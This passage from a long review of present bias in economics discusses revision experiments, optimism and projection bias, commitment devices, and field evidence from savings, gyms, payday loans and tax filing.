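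The method has three conditions:

- The value of the money must not depend on which snack the person gets or how much they work.
- Nothing that people learn between the two choices may change how much they expect the money to be worth to them.
- The researcher must know how the value of money rises with the amount, which is easiest with small sums, where each extra dollar is worth about the same.

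The money should be due long after the second choice, because a week's news is unlikely to change how much someone values a few dollars next year. Work due in a year would also do, since people learn little in a week about how unpleasant it will be.

Strack and Taubinsky consider these conditions plausible in three experiments that asked people how much they would work for money, which were run by Augenblick and Rabin, by Augenblick in his study of short delays, and by Anastassia Fedyk. The Berkeley experiment does not meet the conditions, because its participants traded work in one week against work in the next and could easily have learned something about both. Augenblick and Rabin's estimate of 0.83 is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than the Berkeley estimate of 0.89. Cerrone and colleagues built on Augenblick and Rabin's design and found a similar or stronger bias for work,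 although they paid people only a day or two later.

Pricing accounts for shocks that people foresee correctly on average. It can't separate present bias from a forecast that is wrong on average, because a person who underestimates how hard typing will be also sets too low a price in advance.

### Optimism about free time

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, which psychologists call the "planning fallacy". They may also underestimate how many other demands they will face. Either mistake can lead someone to plan a lot of work for Monday and then put some of it off when Monday comes, even if they have no present bias. This differs from naivety in the β–δ model, where people misjudge their own future impatience.

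Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tested optimism against present bias by telling people about their own past postponements. According to the β–δ model, a naive person given this information will expect a lower β in future and may want more commitment. But they will go on postponing, because how they divide work depends on their actual β. An optimist will realise that Mondays are busier than they thought and plan less work for the next one, so they will have less to postpone.

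The experiment lasted two weeks, and the analysis covers 209 undergraduates. On Monday morning they divided ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could change the division. Each task involved moving 19 on-screen sliders to given positions and typically took 80 seconds. At the start of the second week, a random half saw a neutral summary of whether they had changed their division, along with their planned and actual bedtimes.

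Students responded in both ways. Without the summary, each task a student postponed in the first week was associated with postponing another third of a task in the second. With the summary, this association disappeared, which is consistent with optimism. The students also stated how many extra tasks they would do to make their morning choice more likely to count. The summary raised this number by 0.44 for each task they had postponed, as expected if they had learned about their present bias.

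Breig and colleagues also classified the students in the summary group who had changed their division in the first week: 39% as optimistic, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither. They compared each student with one similar student who had not seen the summary, and counted the student as optimistic if their postponement fell by more and as present-biased if their wish for commitment rose by more. The shares mean little, because about a quarter of students would fall into each group if both comparisons were coin tosses. The main results are firmer, but they too depend largely on the 60 or so students who changed their division in the first week. Half of those students had moved work earlier, so the group as a whole did not procrastinate.

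The students were more clearly optimistic about sleep, going to bed 38 minutes later than planned on average. The summary reduced the share who missed their planned bedtime by 13 percentage points. But a naive present-biased person who plans to sleep at midnight and then watches another episode would make the same forecasting error.

Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024), in *Motivated Procrastination*, manipulated people's beliefs more directly. They assigned each participant a random amount of tedious transcription and gave them an imperfect hint about the amount. Two weeks later, they reminded only half the participants of the hint. Among people whose hint had been bad news, those who got no reminder thought a light workload was 10 percentage points more likely than those who got one did. The researchers then unexpectedly let everyone do some of the work early. For each 10-point increase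 in this belief, people did 7% less that day. Optimism can therefore cause delay without present bias, and people may stay optimistic because they forget bad news. But no participant revised a plan, so the experiment does not show how many revisions come from optimism.

### Judging the future by the present

Projection bias, which made the hungrier office workers order less healthy snacks, can also cause wrong forecasts. The error can go in either direction, since people will promise too much work if they plan when fresh and too little if they plan when exhausted. Projection bias looks like present bias only if people are in a better state when they plan than when they must carry out the plan.

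Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, measured how large an error tiredness could cause in estimates of discounting. In an online experiment, 430 people did ten tedious tasks and stated the wage they would want for one more, either later that day or two days later. Some answered after the first of the ten tasks, and others after the ninth. Everyone had a rest before any extra task, so their tiredness when answering should not have affected how unpleasant the extra task was. Yet those who answered after the ninth task wanted more money for it on either day. Tiredness affected the wage more than the two-day delay did, and a researcher who ignored it could get estimates of the two-day discount factor that differed by up to 44%.

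The gap disappeared in the second session, after the participants had done a full set of tasks. Zhang concludes that they had lacked experience, rather than simply being unable to imagine feeling different. Augenblick and Rabin found a smaller effect of this kind in a seven-week experiment, so experience may not remove it completely. Breig and colleagues suggest that their finding could also reflect optimism, since people who have just finished a batch of typing have been reminded how unpleasant it is.

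### Why revisions lean one way

Strack and Taubinsky still see some value in revision experiments. They think coincidence or selective publication is unlikely to explain why people in most studies revise towards the more immediately pleasant option. Explaining this pattern without present bias would require shocks that produce such revisions in each setting.

Uncertainty about future tastes can explain the snack results only if the rare strong wish is for healthy food, although strong cravings are more familiar for chocolate. Suppose people usually prefer fruit by 1 point but one day in five crave chocolate by 5. A time-consistent person who doesn't know which day it will be orders chocolate, and four times out of five wants to swap it for fruit. In Amsterdam and in the grocery study, people on average moved the other way, toward less healthy food. Some people do want something light after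 a heavy meal, but to explain this shift, such wishes would have to be stronger than cravings for sweets, and in enough people to move the average.

For work, the more natural assumptions make present bias look stronger. People usually learn more about today than about next week, and busy spells usually pass. In either case, a time-consistent person would on average do more on the day than they had planned, so the cut in work that researchers observe implies an even lower β. The third and fifth rows of the table show these two cases, with estimates of 0.85 and 0.78 at the Berkeley value of γ. The estimate could be near or above 1 only if people learned mainly about next week, perhaps because a new timetable comes out, or if a hard day predicted an even harder one.

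Mistaken forecasts are a more serious rival explanation than new information, because optimism consistently pushes revisions in one direction. People who always expect to have more free time next week will keep cutting back on planned work when the day comes. This could account for part of Augenblick and Rabin's estimate, although their participants had seven weeks to learn how unpleasant the typing was. But optimism about free time does not explain why people who planned to eat fruit switch to chocolate, and the design of the Amsterdam experiment largely ruled out projection bias as the cause.

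An experiment could separate optimism from present bias by adding Breig and colleagues' feedback to Augenblick and Rabin's wages. Optimists who learned from the feedback would start asking for more money in advance, closer to what they ask for on the day, while present-biased people would still ask for less in advance, even after repeated feedback.

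## What paying to restrict one's own future choices shows

People who may learn something new next week want to keep their options open, and optimists see no danger in doing so. A present-biased person who knows about the bias has a reason to do the opposite. They expect to make a choice that they don't want now, and may pay to make that choice impossible or expensive. Economists have therefore treated demand for commitment devices as evidence that people foresee a change in their own preferences. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

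1. A time-consistent person gains nothing from having fewer options later, and loses the chance to respond to events.
2. Some people give up money or flexibility to have fewer options later.
3. Those people therefore expect to make a later choice that they do not want now.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who are perfectly patient but judge a reward's value less accurately the further away it is. They reverse their choices as rewards come near, much as present-biased people do. But they have no wish to restrict their future choices, because they will be better informed later. If the argument works, paying for such restrictions can therefore rule out this explanation, which reversed choices alone cannot do.

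The first premise has exceptions, and people may satisfy the second by mistake. How much this matters depends on what people gave up and why.

### Locked savings in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin describe a savings account they designed with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Clients chose either a date or a target sum, and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid 4% a year, the same as an ordinary account. The bank offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one.

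These clients gave up access to their money and got no extra interest for it, as the second premise requires. But many gave up very little. A year later, half of the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2.

A survey one month before the offer asked clients to choose hypothetically between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were more patient in the later choice, as present bias predicts, and 20% were less patient. Women who showed the present-biased pattern were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, although this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. For men the difference was 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open an account. This result fits the β–δ model poorly,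 because the model applies more directly to ice cream than to money.

The offer increased saving. After a year, the average balance of clients assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than that of a control group, a gain equal to about 80% of what they had held at the start. A third group received the same home visit and set savings goals but was not offered the account. Average savings in this group were not statistically different from those in the group assigned to the offer. The clearest difference was that clients assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their balance at all. Of the 110 accounts whose chosen date had passed within the year, clients rolled over the savings in 109. They may have valued the restriction, or they may not have got round to moving the money.

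The account could also protect savings from other people. A woman whose husband or relatives would spend the money has a good reason to lock it away even if her own preferences never change, which is an exception to the first premise. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, because married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, and wives in the area usually held the household's money. But a follow-up to the same experiment makes the explanation hard to dismiss. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account.

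### Contracts that can only lower one's pay

The cost of commitment is easier to see in an experiment on wages. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment with full-time data-entry workers at an Indian firm. The sample was 102 employees, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Workers normally earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days they could set themselves a target. If they met it, they earned the normal rate, and if they missed it, they earned half that rate on everything they had entered.

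Suppose a worker sets a target of 5,000 fields and enters 4,900. They earn 73.5 rupees, instead of the 147 they would have earned without the target. At 5,000 fields, they would have earned 150 rupees with or without it. Economists call such a contract dominated, because it never pays more than the alternative for the same work and sometimes pays less. Workers still set a target 36% of the time.

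Kaur and colleagues estimate that setting a target also raised a worker's output by 6%, about as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. Workers were paid once a week, so on most days the reward came later than the effort. In the β–δ model, an effect of this size implies a β of at most 1/1.18, or about 0.85, which is close to the 0.83 that Augenblick and Rabin estimated for typing.

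The researchers also randomly assigned each worker's payday. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Constant-rate discounting could explain this only if workers discounted by 4% a day, which would make a reward a year away worth less than a millionth of the same reward today. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49% more likely to choose targets.

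Confusion cannot easily explain this pattern. Many workers tried the targets early on, and with experience the choice became more closely related to how much their output varied over the pay week. After two months, workers whose output rose sharply near payday were 20 percentage points more likely to set targets than those whose output rose little. Some workers may also have set targets to impress the employer or because goals are motivating, but neither motive explains why those who slackened most when payday was far off were more likely to choose them.

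Workers were no more likely to set a target the evening before than on the morning of the working day, which does not fit present bias, since a present-biased person should be keener on hard work when it is further away. Kaur and colleagues suggest that by the morning, workers knew more about things that could make them miss a target, such as a slow network or a long commute. Where there was little such uncertainty, demand for targets was higher the evening before. The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, so it is less secure than the findings about paydays.

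### Paying to stay sober

In *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), Frank Schilbach studied 229 low-income workers in India for three weeks and paid some of them for arriving sober, as measured by a breathalyser. The payments reduced daytime drinking and raised savings by 50%, and extra income and lower spending on alcohol do not seem to account for the whole increase. When he offered a choice between payments that depended on sobriety and payments that did not, over half were willing to give up money for the incentive to stay sober.

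This is stronger evidence for the second premise than the Philippine accounts provide, because the workers gave up cash rather than access to a small deposit. But the change they foresaw is harder to identify. They may have expected to overvalue a drink once it was within reach, or known that after one drink they would want another. Some may have wanted an excuse to refuse drinks from friends, which would require no change in their own preferences.

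### Asking for more exercise and for less

People can choose commitment they don't want because they misjudge what an offer is worth. Suppose a restrictive contract is worth $1 less than no contract to everyone in a group, but each person misjudges its value by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $2. About 31% will then choose the contract. Similar errors will lead some people who would benefit from the contract to refuse it, but if most people have little use for commitment, mistaken acceptances will outnumber mistaken refusals.

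A higher price helps distinguish mistakes from real demand. If the contract in this example cost another $5, only about one person in a thousand would choose it by mistake. At Berkeley, a price of 25 cents put off most of the people who had chosen commitment when it was free.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for such mistakes in a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. They offered some contracts that penalised people for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. Neither type had a financial advantage. A present-biased person may want help to exercise more, but it is hard to see why the same person would also choose to be penalised for exercising too often. Yet about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer.

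Many people took the contracts for more visits, and those contracts significantly increased exercise. Whether someone took one had little relation to how time-inconsistent they were, or thought they were, as measured by a separate task. So a contract can change behaviour even if the people who choose it are not the ones it was meant for.

Carrera and colleagues also gave some participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency. These participants' demand for commitment fell, but it should have risen if people choose commitment because they know they are time-inconsistent.

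### Why a person who understands the bias may refuse

A small example can explain that fall. Suppose running gives a person 10 points of benefit later, but causes 6 points of discomfort on easy days (40% of days), 9 on middling days (40%) and 18 on hard days (20%). The person has a β of 0.8 and a δ of 1. In advance, they want to run on easy and middling days. On the day, the benefit counts for only 8 points, so they run only on easy days.

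The table gives the average points per day the person expects from different contracts, judged in advance. The penalties are also in points and fall due later. The partly naive person's β̂ is 0.85.

| Contract | Naive person expects | Partly naive person expects | Sophisticated person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Must run every day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pay 1 for each missed run | 1.8 | **1.8** | 1.0 |
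| Pay 1.5 for each missed run | 1.7 | **1.7** | **1.7** |
| Pay 3 for each missed run | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Bold marks contracts that the person would choose over having none. The last column is also what all three people actually get.*

The sophisticated person refuses the obligation to run every day. Running on middling days would gain them an average of 0.4 points a day (40% of (10 − 9)), but running on hard days would lose them 1.6 (20% of (18 − 10)). They also refuse the penalty of 3, because they would still skip hard days and lose an average of 0.6 points a day in penalties, more than they would gain from running on middling days. They accept the penalty of 1.5, which is just enough to make them run on middling days and loses them an average of only 0.3 points a day for skipping hard ones.

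A person who accepts the smallest penalty, 1, pays it on 60% of days and runs no more often than before. On a middling day they compare a cost of 9 with 80% of 11, or 8.8, and stay at home. The sophisticated person foresees this and refuses the contract. The partly naive person accepts because they expect to compare the 9 with 85% of 11, or about 9.4, and run. The naive person sees no need for a contract, since they expect to run on middling days anyway.

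Demand for this contract is therefore highest among people who partly understand their bias. Information can raise or lower demand, because a hint that made a naive person partly naive would lead them to accept the contract, while learning the full extent of their bias would lead a partly naive person to refuse it. The least and the most aware people may both refuse, so a lack of demand is poor evidence against present bias.

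Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of procrastination calibrated to realistic values. In his model, whether people commit depends on how much the value of their time varies from day to day, how much they lose by delaying, how naive they are, and what the commitment costs. The benefits people expect from commitment are often smaller than its costs, so commitment devices could be rare even if present bias were common.

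### Commitments that fail

Real savers seem to have fallen into the trap shown in the table. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that offering commitment makes fully sophisticated people better off but may harm partly sophisticated ones. Even a small error can cause this harm. In the running example, the smallest penalty that works is 1.25, but a person who thinks their β is 0.81 when it is 0.80 would calculate that about 1.12 is enough. With that penalty, they would skip the run on every middling day and incur the penalty as well, losing about 0.67 points a day compared with having no contract.

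John tested the idea in the Philippines with 913 people on low incomes. Some could open an account that committed them to regular deposits, and they chose both the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. About 27% accepted, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, compared with 42% of another group offered an account that only restricted withdrawals. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55% of those who opened the regular-deposit account defaulted and lost money.

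John attributes the defaults to many clients having chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. People whose survey answers suggested that they were present-biased and knew it were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, which supports this explanation. The defaults alone would be weaker evidence, because a time-consistent client might also default after losing a job. Such a client may have knowingly accepted the risk of losing money if circumstances changed, although it is hard to believe that more than half of the clients expected to lose money.

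The gym contracts seem to have done harm too, despite increasing exercise. Using a β–δ model, Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them made people worse off on average. A simple payment for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently. This estimate depends on the model being right about what people really want, but the evidence that many people chose the contracts by mistake doesn't require that assumption.

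### What kind of change people foresee

Someone who knowingly pays for a restriction, and not to keep money from a spouse or to please an employer, must foresee a later choice that they object to now. That objection need not come from present bias. The person in the earlier example has no present bias, but their weekly discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.85 during March. On 1 March, they value the $110 due on 5 April at about $85.10 and the $100 due on 29 March at about $81.50. If they foresee that they will grow less patient and take the $100, they will pay up to about $3.70 on 1 March to prevent it.

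Foreseen cravings can have the same effect, and may have done so among Schilbach's drinkers. Some economists also think that people pay to avoid the strain of resisting a temptation, even one they would have resisted. If so, people may want fewer options without expecting to choose differently.

The data-entry experiment narrows down the cause the most. Output rose and fell with paydays that the researchers had assigned at random, and the workers with the largest swings were the most likely to set targets. A general decline in patience over time would explain neither result. These workers seem to have foreseen that they would find it harder to work hard while the reward was still some days away. The finding applies to some workers at one firm, and even they chose the ordinary contract most of the time. But it is good evidence that some people foresee that their preferences will change with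 how near a reward is, and will risk part of their wages to counter the change.

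## Evidence from gyms, loans, benefits and other everyday behaviour

Researchers could vary the Indian data-entry workers' paydays and offer them targets, but they have no such control over the behaviour recorded in gym registers, credit-card balances and tax returns. These records show what large numbers of people did with their own money, and seldom what those people had planned. Economists must therefore infer the plans from a model of the whole decision, which specifies how pleasant each option is, what people expect and how they discount the future. They then look for the values of β and δ that best reproduce the recorded choices.

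### Separating β from δ

Someone who rarely goes to the gym may care little about next year's health or may simply hate exercise, and we can't tell which from a register of visits. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove more generally, in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, that whatever values of β and δ a researcher assumes, some set of likes and dislikes fits the recorded choices exactly.

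Researchers therefore need an extra assumption, usually an exclusion restriction, which says that some circumstance affects what a person can expect later but not how much they enjoy an option today. If that circumstance changes what people choose today, they must be giving the future some weight, and the size of the change shows how much.

Abbring and colleagues use margarine as an example. Suppose households grow attached to the brand they last bought. The price of a rival brand does not affect how much a household enjoys the tub it buys today, but it helps predict future prices, which matter to a household about to form a habit. A study that used this idea and assumed a constant discount rate estimated a weekly discount factor, δ, of only 0.41.

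One such response is not enough to measure present bias. Suppose an announcement that an action will be worth one unit more next month raises its value to a person today by 0.40. Then βδ = 0.40, which fits a present-biased person with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5, but also an unbiased person (β = 1) with a δ of 0.4. A second announcement, about a same-sized benefit two months away, would raise today's value by βδ², which is 0.20 for the first person and 0.16 for the second. For the first person, dividing 0.20 by 0.40 gives δ = 0.5, and dividing 0.40 by 0.5 gives β = 0.8. Researchers therefore need at least three periods of data.

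Small measurement errors change these estimates a lot. If the researcher measured the second response as 0.18 instead of 0.20, δ would be estimated at 0.45 and β at 0.89. A measurement of 0.22 would give 0.55 and 0.73. Abbring and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a million people with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. Across 100 simulated data sets, the separate estimates of β and δ varied widely, while their product stayed close to 0.40. When they fitted a model without present bias to such data, it gave a δ of 0.40. The very low weekly δ for margarine may therefore partly reflect present bias.

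Economists have used exclusion restrictions to study present bias in decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated bed nets. The mammogram study included a proof that its method could recover the discount factors, but two researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. They think the method may still work for mammograms and does work for welfare benefits. But Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals poorly, and suggest looking for settings where people reveal a wish to restrict their own choices. The more convincing field studies have relied on features of this kind, such as a choice of contracts, a stated forecast or an asset that is hard to sell.

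### Food that runs out before the next payment

Monthly benefits offer a simple test of present bias because the money has to last a known time. Suppose a household has $300 for 30 days of food, can't borrow, values spending c at log c, and has a δ of 1. Without present bias, it spends $10 every day.

With a β of 0.9, the household gives today a weight of 1 and each of the 29 remaining days a weight of 0.9. It therefore spends 1/(1 + 29 × 0.9) of the money on the first day, or $11.07. It divides what is left in the same way each morning. By the middle of the month it spends about $10.30 a day, and on the last day it has $7.20 left.

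A household with a constant discount rate would need a daily δ of about 0.985 to produce the same overall fall of 35%. At that rate, a dollar's worth of pleasure a year from now would be worth less than half a cent today. Hardly anyone is that impatient about everything, so a modest β is the more believable explanation. Martinez, Meier and Sprenger, in *Procrastination in the Field*, cite Shapiro (2005) and Fang and Silverman (2009) for arguments of this type, in which constant discounting can fit the data only at an implausible rate.

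The argument rules out a constant discount rate but leaves other explanations. A household may eat well early in the month because it shops once and fresh food spoils. People who share food may each eat quickly for fear that the others will. An unexpected bill can also use up the money by the third week, although good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many households.

The shape of the decline is another check. With a constant discount rate and the same logarithmic values, spending falls by the same percentage every day, while with present bias it falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. But a household that buys food in bulk can spend heavily in the first week and still eat evenly, so this check requires records of meals.

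### Credit-card debt beside a house and a pension

Many American households borrow on credit cards while building wealth in other forms. Kuchler and Pagel, in *Sticking to Your Plan*, report that most households have a credit card and that more than half of these carry debt from month to month. Households that carry debt owe almost $13,000 on average, typically at interest rates well above 10%.

A constant discount rate has trouble explaining why the same people save for retirement and borrow on credit cards. Someone patient enough to build up a pension over decades should rarely pay card interest to spend a little sooner. In *A Debt Puzzle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2001) tried to explain the borrowing with ordinary reasons, such as incomes that rise with age, temporary losses of income and savings that are hard to reach in an emergency.

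Present bias offers a way to reconcile them. People with a low β and a high δ want to spend now but save from next year on. They run up debt on a credit card, which they can use at any time, and also put money into a house or a pension, where they can't easily spend it later.

Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, a study whose published version appeared in 2026, turned this idea into an estimate. Their model follows households from working life to death, with uncertain income, children, credit cards, Social Security, bequests, and both liquid and illiquid assets. They computed four figures for each of four age groups:

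- the share of households that carry card debt
- the average amount they carry
- the average net wealth of households with card debt
- the average net wealth of households without it

They then searched for the preferences that made simulated households match all sixteen figures as closely as possible.

The best match was a β of 0.50 and a δ of 0.99. If the periods are years, such a household would give up about $2 of spending next year to spend $1 more now, but only about $1.01 in two years to spend $1 more next year. The third estimate, a relative risk aversion of 1.3, means the value of an extra dollar falls slightly faster than under the logarithmic values used above.

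The wealth figures help answer the objection that impatient households borrow and patient ones save. If that were the full explanation, households with card debt should have little wealth. The model has to match how much they actually have.

The estimate of β is less secure than the argument for some present bias. Abbring and colleagues point out that in the life-cycle study's own simulations, many combinations of a higher β and a lower δ fit almost as well as the best one. The estimate also depends on how hard the model assumes it is to turn a house or a pension into cash. If it is harder than that, less present bias is needed to explain why households borrow on cards in bad years. Some people may also carry card debt because they misjudge what it costs them, which would look like impatience in a model with only β and δ.

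### Paying for gym visits that never happen

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier used people's choice of gym contract to infer how they had expected to behave. They followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. At two of the clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month for a membership that renewed automatically until they cancelled, or buy a year's membership that lapsed unless they renewed it. They could also buy ten visits for $100.

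Members who paid the full monthly fee went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. That cost them $17.27 a visit, when they could have paid $10. About 80% of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and on average they lost about $600 of the $1,400 they spent.

Overpaying alone doesn't show a mistake, because a sophisticated person might buy a flat-rate membership as a commitment device that makes every visit free on the day. But in a survey, gym users predicted 9.50 visits a month, while actual attendance was 4.17. Monthly members also let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost full-fee members $187. They were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after a year, although they had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

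Slow cancellation points to naivety, as a simple example shows. Suppose cancelling is a nuisance equivalent to losing $15, and each day of delay wastes $1. To a person with a β of 0.7, cancelling today feels like a cost of $15, while cancelling tomorrow feels like 0.7 × $16, or $11.20. A naive person therefore puts it off, sure that they will cancel tomorrow, and makes the same comparison the next day. A sophisticated person foresees that they may keep putting it off. They would accept a delay of six days, which feels like 0.7 × $21, or $14.70, but not of seven.

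DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long gym members would put off cancelling if the hassle of cancelling varied from day to day. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would delay for about five days, and one with a β of 0.5 for less than 15. A naive person with a β of 0.7 would delay for more than 60 days, as the members did. This match disappears if the hassle varies much more from day to day, because a naive person would then soon meet a day on which cancelling was easy.

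They weighed nine explanations in all, counting foreseen and unforeseen present bias separately. The table shows six of them.

| Explanation | Overpaying per visit | Predicting too many visits | Cancelling late | Monthly members staying longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Present bias, foreseen | Yes | No | No | No |
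| Present bias, not foreseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimating one's future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure from sales staff | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

*Whether each explanation accounts for each finding, according to DellaVigna and Malmendier.*

Sales pressure may have played some part, but staff hiding the cheaper option can't be the whole explanation. A health insurer told its members in writing that they could pay $6 a visit or take a discount on a flat-rate contract. The 1,566 who chose the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

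Overestimating one's future efficiency is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People who overestimate how organised they will be will also expect to exercise more than they do and to cancel on time, even if they give no extra weight to the present. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this explanation makes the same predictions as present bias. The gym records are therefore strong evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour, but much weaker evidence that β is below 1. A β of 0.7 reproduces the delays if present bias is the cause.

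### What payday borrowers expect of themselves

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States they typically cost $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%, and borrowers renew most of them within a month. An earlier study took long strings of renewals that ended in default as evidence of naivety, on the grounds that a sophisticated borrower would have defaulted sooner and saved the interest. But a time-consistent borrower might also keep renewing in the hope of a rare large payment, and default when it doesn't arrive.

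Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, avoided this problem by asking borrowers for forecasts and offering them an incentive. In early 2019 they surveyed 1,205 customers in 41 shops of a large lender in Indiana. On average, these borrowers put their chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks at 70%. In the group that received no incentive, 74% did. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, and the others were right on average. A panel of 103 experts had expected borrowers to underestimate it by 30 points.

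These forecasts show how well people predict their own behaviour, but not whether they are present-biased. To test for present bias, the researchers offered $100, payable about 12 weeks later, to anyone who stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed money people would accept instead.

Suppose a time-consistent borrower expects the offer to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. They have a 30% chance of not borrowing even without the offer, and would then gain the full $100. They have a 20% chance of giving up a loan because of the offer. Such a loan is worth between $0 and $100 to them, so they gain about $50 on average by giving it up. The offer is therefore worth about 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or $40. A borrower who values the offer at more than $40 must value avoiding the loan more now than they expect to when they decide whether to borrow.

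On average, borrowers valued the offer 30% more than they would have if they were time-consistent and indifferent to risk. They were averse to risk, which should have lowered their valuation. Allcott and colleagues estimate that borrowers' true β is between 0.74 and 0.83, and that borrowers expect their future β to be between 0.76 and 0.87 (β̂).

This is the best-identified estimate among these cases because two separate answers determine the two parameters. Borrowers' forecasts show their naivety, and the value they put on the $100 offer shows how much they want to change their own behaviour. The valuation is the weaker measure, since the earlier gym experiment found that people often misjudge the value of unfamiliar contracts, and some borrowers may have overvalued the offer for the same reason. But 54% said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% said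 they would not like it at all.

The borrowers understood their own bias much better than the gym members did. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers learn because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they face the choice repeatedly. A monthly gym fee is easy to overlook and requires no decision. But knowing about the bias did not enable the borrowers to overcome it, since most of them borrowed again, as they had predicted.

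### Tax returns

Heidhues and Strack showed that a rush to file tax returns before the deadline does not by itself prove present bias. *Procrastination in the Field* addresses this problem with 22,526 returns from free tax-help centres in Boston between 2005 and 2008. The filers had an average income of about $17,000 and were owed refunds of about $1,400, so most had a strong reason to file early.

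Martinez, Meier and Sprenger estimated when people would file their tax returns if they discounted the future at a constant rate and the nuisance of filing varied from day to day. About 80% more people filed in the last seven days before the deadline than this model predicted. The model could explain so much delay only if people were extremely impatient, and people that impatient should not have responded to the 2008 stimulus payments, which the tax authority's publicity linked to filing. But people due a payment filed about two days earlier, roughly as a model with present bias predicted.

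The best rival explanation is still that the difficulty of filing varied from day to day in an unusual pattern. Queues at the centres and late paperwork could make filing harder in some weeks than in others. Martinez and colleagues report that difficulty or shocks alone would need extreme values to explain the rush, but they could test only the kinds of shock they thought to include.

### Students who set their own deadlines

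Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, studied deadlines among New York University students, who alphabetised lists of 150 or 200 words on a website in their own time. Some had one week to do a single list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Within these groups, some had only the final deadline and others could set themselves earlier, binding ones. Some of those with three lists had to meet evenly spaced deadlines.

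Many students set themselves earlier deadlines, but neither these nor the imposed ones raised completion rates. Students often started close to the deadline and made mistakes, and the website showed only that a mistake existed, not where it was. The deadline took away the time they needed to try again. Those who gave up on one list tended to abandon the rest.

Students whom Bisin and Hyndman classed as present-biased finished a single list later than the others, but finished three lists at about the same pace. The researchers conclude that repeated tasks encourage self-control, perhaps by prompting people to make private plans. This would limit how far results from one-off tasks apply to everyday life, where many chores recur. But the researchers identified present-biased students by low self-rated conscientiousness, which may reflect disorganisation as much as discounting, and only 81 students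 had the single list. The result is suggestive but needs repeating with a direct measure of β.

### Whether laboratory measures predict everyday choices

The tax study provides the strongest link between laboratory choices and everyday behaviour. In 2007 and 2008, 1,114 of the filers also chose between sums of money paid on different dates. Relative to the constant-rate prediction, those whose choices were present-biased filed later than the others, and the difference was largest near the deadline.

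This is surprising, because people who can borrow and save shouldn't reveal their present bias (β) in choices about money. A shortage of cash, the usual explanation for such choices, can't easily explain this pattern. People who are short of cash will take $35 today rather than $50 next month, but they should hurry to collect a $1,400 refund. Present bias predicts both taking the money now and putting off the paperwork.

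Other attempts to predict behaviour from measures of present bias have been less successful. Martinez and colleagues cite a study of bed nets by Mahajan and Tarozzi (2011), in which laboratory measures had little power to predict the present bias that the researchers inferred from people's purchases. In the Philippine savings experiment, reversals over money predicted which women, but not which men, would open a locked account.

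People also behave inconsistently with the money they win. In *Procrastination and Impatience*, some students gave up a return of more than 2% over two weeks to receive a cheque immediately. Of these students, 57.8% then took more than two weeks to cash it, and 31.4% took more than four. Those who waited this long could have had the larger sum by the time they went to the bank. A naive present-biased person might do this, expecting to go to the bank tomorrow. But the delay also means that choosing the earlier payment in a laboratory need not reflect a wish to spend the money soon.

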